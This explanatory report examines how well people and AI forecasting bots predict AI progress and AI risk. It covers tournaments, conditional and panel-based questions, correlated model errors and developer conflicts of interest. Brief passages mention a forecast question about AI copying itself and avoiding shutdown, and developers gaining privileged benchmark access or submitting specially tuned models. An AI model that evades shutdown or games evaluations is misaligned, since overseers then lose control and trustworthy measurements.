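A separate score for AI questions would be too imprecise to be very informative if it covered only one season. The professionals answered 99 questions in the spring, which gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points. If ten of those were about AI, the margin for them alone would be at least 11 points, as large as the professionals' lead in 2024. Metaculus would have to pool many seasons, and the bots would keep changing during that time.

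Tournament questions about AI are also often about companies and governments. Metaculus's examples from the spring include whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March and whether the US government would still be treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on 1 May. A forecaster can do well on these by following the news and knowing how slowly regulators and courts move, which is a different skill from predicting what the next model can do.

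### Why a model might expect too little

Old training data alone don't explain the errors in CUSP, though they are the obvious explanation for forecasts of slow progress, since data that end in 2023 describe an AI field in which GPT-4 was new. The training data of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 end only two months apart, yet GPT-4o's median date was 26 months late and Llama 3.3's was four months late. Llama 3.3's good date score is probably luck, because it gave dates around mid-2025 for many questions, and mid-2025 happened to be near the middle of the period.

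Wu and colleagues tried to test whether missing knowledge was to blame by letting models search the web for material from before their training cutoff. For events after the cutoff, this raised GPT-5.4's date score only from 0.24 to 0.31. They conclude that knowledge isn't enough. But the search gave the models no newer information, so the experiment shows only that more reading about the period before the cutoff doesn't help much. Testing whether old data cause late forecasts would require letting a model read everything published up to the day before each question opened, roughly as tournament bots do.

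These studies show little sign of another possible cause, hedging towards 50%, which would make a model's forecasts look too cautious if a big advance happened. On CUSP's yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4's average confidence was 70%, but it was right 50% of the time, and the other models were overconfident too. The predictions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were also overconfident.

The models' biases also differed, with some leaning towards "no" and others towards "yes". Of the advances that had happened, GPT-4o predicted only 19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 27%, while GPT-5.4 predicted 64% and Llama 3.3 93%. GPT-5.4 answered "yes" almost as often to the altered versions, so its 64% reflects a tendency to answer "yes" rather than insight. An organiser therefore can't assume that a new model will have the old one's bias.

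Third, models may rely on base rates from a slower period. Metaculus tells its own bots to consider what will happen if nothing changes, and to give that extra weight because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for the tournament as a whole, since 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring resolved "no", but it could hurt forecasts about AI benchmarks, where the best score can change by several points in a month. Nobody seems to have tested this, although it would be easy to run the same bot with and without that instruction and compare its forecasts on AI questions.

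Relying on the recent pace can also lead to wrong forecasts. One CUSP question was whether any AI system would score at least 90% on Aider Polyglot, a programming test, by June 2025. GPT-5.4, which could search the web, found scores of about 85% and wrongly answered "yes" because progress had been so fast. The AI Digest's readers made the same mistake in 2025 about SWE-bench Verified, another programming test.

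### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

If people and models both expect too little progress, combining their forecasts will help less than it does on other subjects. The table uses a benchmark forecast on which a person and a model each typically miss by 36 points. In the first row, their errors are independent and have no consistent direction. In the other rows, each has a consistent error of 30 points plus an independent error of 20 points.

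| Direction of the consistent error | Typical miss of either alone | Typical miss of their average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 25 |
| Both too low | 36 | 33 |
| One too low, one too high | 36 | 14 |

When both forecasts are too low, the effect is the same as an error correlation of about 0.69. If the model's forecast were too high instead, the average would be much more accurate than either forecast, even though the model itself would be no more accurate.

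Some evidence suggests that people and models err in the same direction. People underestimated scores on MATH, MMLU and FrontierMath, and all six models in CUSP expected OSWorld-Verified to improve more slowly than it did. A year earlier, the AI Digest's readers had also underestimated scores on the original OSWorld. People and models are likely to share errors because models learn from what people have written about AI, and bots that search the web will find the same forecasts and charts that people use.

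But the evidence is thin. People and language models forecast different questions and different years. The clearest case of models underestimating progress comes from one benchmark, and those models probably couldn't see its trend. People and models have also both overestimated progress, on SWE-bench Verified and Aider Polyglot, which would be a shared error in the opposite direction. CUSP's late dates can't settle the matter because of how CUSP chose its questions, and the low slopes in Bansal and colleagues' experiment aren't evidence of pessimism.

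A shared tendency to underestimate AI progress is plausible, and it is likely in older models without web access. It is unknown whether the best bots of late 2026 have it.

Wu and colleagues collected dates from people and from GPT-4o for the same AI advances, so they could start by working out how often both were too early or too late on the same ones. Their choice of questions would inflate the result, because both groups will tend to look late when every advance in the set has already happened. A sound test needs questions with fixed dates and unknown answers, like those in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its organisers could give each new survey to several current bots on the day it opens, hide the panel's answers from them, and record whether each forecast turned out too high or too low.

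## Forecasting AI risks: long horizons, conditional questions and shared errors

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to long-run questions about catastrophe, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find near-term events that can serve as proxies for the long-run outcome. Forecasters usually learn within a few years whether they misjudged an AI benchmark, but they may never learn whether 5% was a good estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century.

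### Rare disasters and track records

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* (2023) gives the example of a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or another large catastrophe. Suppose this is the chance each year, and that one forecaster always says 2% while another always says 0%. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, the first scores 0.0004 in every quiet year and the second scores 0. The chance of 20 quiet years in a row is about two-thirds, and after such a run the forecaster who says 0% has the better record. In a year with a catastrophe, the first scores 0.96 and the second scores 1. That difference offsets the first forecaster's losses from 99 quiet years, but it comes too late for decision-makers, who needed to know whom to trust before the catastrophe.

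If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score forecasts of extinction, and if it survived, that would be only weak evidence against them. Suppose one group gives extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and another gives it 1%, and you trust them equally. If humanity survives to 2100, your trust in the second group should rise from 50% to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.94), or about 51%.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the whole industry planned around. Forecasts of fast AI progress may likewise attract money and talent that speed it up. A warning about a risk can instead lead governments to prevent the disaster, and the forecaster then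 gets a worse score even though the warning was useful.

### Near-term accuracy and views on extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was run partly to find out whether accurate forecasters hold particular views about long-run risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

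By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could compare participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were not noticeably more or less worried than inaccurate ones.

This was a weak test, though. Luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions, and it pulls correlations towards zero. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.2. Some questions were also about subjects, such as hydrogen prices, that may have little to do with judging AI risk. The next set of questions resolves in 2030.

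For now, the results give no good basis for weighting risk forecasts by track record, and the choice of weights greatly affects the combined estimate. Giving superforecasters 16 times the experts' weight, the ratio the Good Judgment Project used between the best and the median member of its ordinary teams, would put the chance of extinction at about 1.3%. Reversing the weights would put it at 5.7%. Weighting by accuracy on the tournament's AI benchmarks would favour the experts, who underestimated progress by less. Other forecasters with good records also disagree with the superforecasters. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool* notes that Samotsvety expected more transformative change from AI than the tournament's forecasters did. Until there is better evidence, an organiser should probably report each group's estimate separately instead of combining them.

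Estimates of very low probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament had not tested this.

### Months of argument, little agreement

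Participants in the 2022 tournament could earn money by persuading others. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when events are unlikely to prove them wrong. In line with this, the people most concerned about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run.

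Participants who commented on the announcement gave more practical explanations. They had mostly exchanged written comments with anonymous teammates, and one recalled that replies often took more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a more intensive format that the Forecasting Research Institute tried in spring 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, held video calls and learned to summarise each other's arguments well.

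The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which covered extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even the worried group's change had little to do with the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

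The two groups agreed on more than these numbers suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the worried group 40%. They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would come to dominate events. The sceptics' median date was 2450 and the worried group's was 2045, so no tournament can settle the disagreement soon.

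### A risk question with an experimental answer

One question about AI risk that was answered quickly is whether language models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, as governments and AI companies fear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 novices. Over eight weeks, one group could use only the internet, while the other could also use leading language models. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core tasks (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 who also had models (5.2%).

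Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these figures before the results were in (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models | Models' predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 times |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 times |
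| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 times |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 times |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The overall median forecast was about 5 percentage points too high for the internet group and 22 points too high for the group with models. The error for the internet group could be chance, because a true success rate of 12% would fairly often produce five or fewer successes among 76 people. The error for the group with models is too large to be chance. At a true rate of 27%, about 21 of its 77 people would have succeeded, but only four did. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes would be less than 1%.

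The trial is much less informative about how much the models helped. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, which includes the doubling that superforecasters predicted. In an analysis designed afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on the core tasks about 1.3-fold, but this interval was also wide. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, yet their medians imply the same 1.3-fold effect. The match may well be a coincidence, but a forecaster can misjudge how hard a task is and still judge correctly how much a tool will help.

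Superforecasters had the most accurate medians, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. More importantly, the same kinds of forecasters who underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks overestimated it here. A model can answer hard questions about laboratory work and still fail to help a novice complete it. As with SWE-bench Verified, raising every forecast to correct for past underestimates would have made these less accurate.

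Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months after the first survey, they told forecasters the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nobody yet knows whether that change made the forecasts more accurate, and the absence of such an outbreak in 2028 would provide little evidence either way.

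### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event on the supposition that another happens. It can connect a distant risk to something people will observe sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a worried forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. The forecaster also thinks a certain near-term event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their estimate of the risk will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. These numbers are consistent because

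20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%.

Consistency doesn't make any of them right, but it does commit the forecaster to a response before the evidence arrives.

In the 2023 project, participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects, a common topic in debates about risk, were even less useful.

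People may also not respond to evidence as they said they would, and the laboratory study allows a rough check. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a 2026 trial had found a particular success rate with models. The median risk of a major outbreak was 0.7% if the rate was 25%, and 0.3% if it was 5%. Forecasters had expected 27% from the real trial and then learned that the figure was 5.2%. Their conditional forecasts implied that their risk estimates should fall by more than half, but the median fell by a third. This is only weak evidence that people responded too little, because the figures are rounded medians and the hypothetical trial took place a year after the real one.

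Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. The organiser has to cancel the forecast if the condition is never met, and otherwise has to wait for the outcome, which may be decades away.

The most serious problem arises when someone uses conditional forecasts to choose a policy. These forecasts don't show how a decision-maker's choices would change the probability of an outcome, although Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a bare probability lacks that information. As Alexander explains in his November 2026 research agenda, a bad economy might make the Democrats more likely to win an election and then continue after it. A correct forecast would link a Democratic victory to a bad economy even if the party did nothing to cause it.

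The same thing could happen with AI rules. In the invented example below, strict rules halve the risk of disaster with or without early warning signs, but governments are much more likely to pass them if such signs appear.

| Situation | Chance of strict rules | Risk with rules | Risk without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs (20% likely) | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No warning signs (80% likely) | 10% | 1% | 2% |
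| Both situations combined | 24% | 7.0% | 2.9% |

A forecaster who got every number right would give a 7.0% risk if governments pass strict rules and 2.9% if they don't. A minister who read only those two figures would conclude that the rules more than double the risk.

One solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each situation, as in the first two rows. That soon becomes impractical for people, since ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, but Alexander points out that an AI system could forecast them all for a little more money. At least one company already does something similar. Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works, and it can succeed only if somebody has thought of the conditions that matter.

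AI systems may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found this in a test about a year before Alexander wrote. Experts he spoke to there thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters on such questions, and the institute expected a better measurement within a few months. The institute is also testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what that decision causes. They can't do this with the real world, so good results in the game would be encouraging but wouldn't show that AI systems can forecast the effects of AI policy.

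### Asking what a panel will say

When a question has no objective answer, an organiser can ask forecasters to predict how a future panel will judge it. In 2025 LEAP gave its panellists slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario.

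The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a share of votes isn't the probability of an event. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose one panellist is certain that progress will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Another sees a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everybody calls it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to. Both can forecast a share of 23%, but the first sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while the second sees a 23% chance. If the second panellist gave the most likely share instead of the average, they would answer 0%.

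After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The original reading had some basis, because the average expected share equals the probability that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose that scenario. But that probability is about a panellist's opinion, and it mixes uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about how people will describe it.

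A later survey avoided the confusion by asking for a probability directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The term here means, roughly, AI that outperforms strong professionals at most non-physical work. The median expert answered 80%. The outcome will still depend on who is on the panel by then and how they interpret the definition. One question from the 2022 tournament depends on whether a single person, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, affirms by 2030 that such AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

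An organiser who doesn't want to wait for outcomes can reward people for predicting what other forecasters say today. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic and extinction risk. The institute is testing whether this skill is an early sign of long-run accuracy. The pattern may have a simpler explanation. If people assume others think as they do, those whose views are close to the typical answer will predict it best, whether or not it is correct. Karger and colleagues found something like this among people strongly concerned about AI, who overestimated other people's long-run risk forecasts.

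### Many bots, few models

Bots can answer any number of these questions, but ten bots that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) note in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that leading forecasting systems still mostly use off-the-shelf language models, with their own methods for gathering information. The best bots on Metaculus relied heavily on versions of GPT-5. If a model is wrong about AI risk, many bots built on it could make the same mistake.

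Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how similar the errors of different companies' models are. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 568 Metaculus questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single noisy forecaster.

That goes further than the figure supports, because errors measured against the same outcomes tend to be correlated anyway. If two models' forecasts had nothing to do with each other or with the outcomes, their errors would still have a correlation of

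outcome variance / (outcome variance + forecast variance).

If half the events happen and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, this is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared fault. The models are also old and couldn't search for news.

Aitchison and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing forecasts with one another instead of with outcomes. They tested five newer models on 113 questions and looked for the best way to combine five forecasts per question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that replacing either one lowered the combined score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered it by about 1.7 points because its forecasts differed more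 from the others', even though it was only the third most accurate model alone. The researchers chose the best combination and measured its score on the same questions, so the exact figures may not hold for other questions. They also work for Mantic, which sells AI forecasts.

As models improve, their errors may become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one set of tests, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Those tests didn't involve forecasting. Nobody appears to have measured whether the best bots of 2026 make the same errors about AI risk, because too few questions on that subject have resolved.

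There is also no good evidence yet on whether models' errors spread to people who consult them. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but this shift was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the crowd's movement towards the correct answers. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It also used later models than the ones people could have consulted in early 2023.

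### Developers with a stake in the answer

Some of the companies whose progress and risks people want to forecast also build AI forecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists entries from xAI and Google DeepMind among the leaders. A developer might gain from forecasts that its products will improve quickly or are unlikely to cause harm. It can also affect how forecasting questions resolve by deciding what to release and which test results to publish.

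Conflicts of this kind have already affected how people measure AI. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The model Meta submitted to a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the version it released. These cases show that developers can influence evaluations in their own favour, but not that any developer has biased a model's forecasts.

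Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which is difficult when those organisations make the best tools. Their report disclosed that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had written most of the first draft, while people directed, checked and revised the work. Harford worries more broadly that powerful companies could use trusted forecasting systems to shape the future as well as predict it.

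Researchers have found no sign that models favour their own research ideas, but models could still be biased about their developers' safety records. One could test for this by asking several companies' models the same near-term questions about each of those companies, such as whether the company will report a serious safety incident within six months. If Grok's forecasts for xAI were consistently more optimistic than other models' forecasts, but its forecasts for Google were not, that would suggest a bias. Comparing the forecasts with what happened would then show whether Grok's were too optimistic or better informed.
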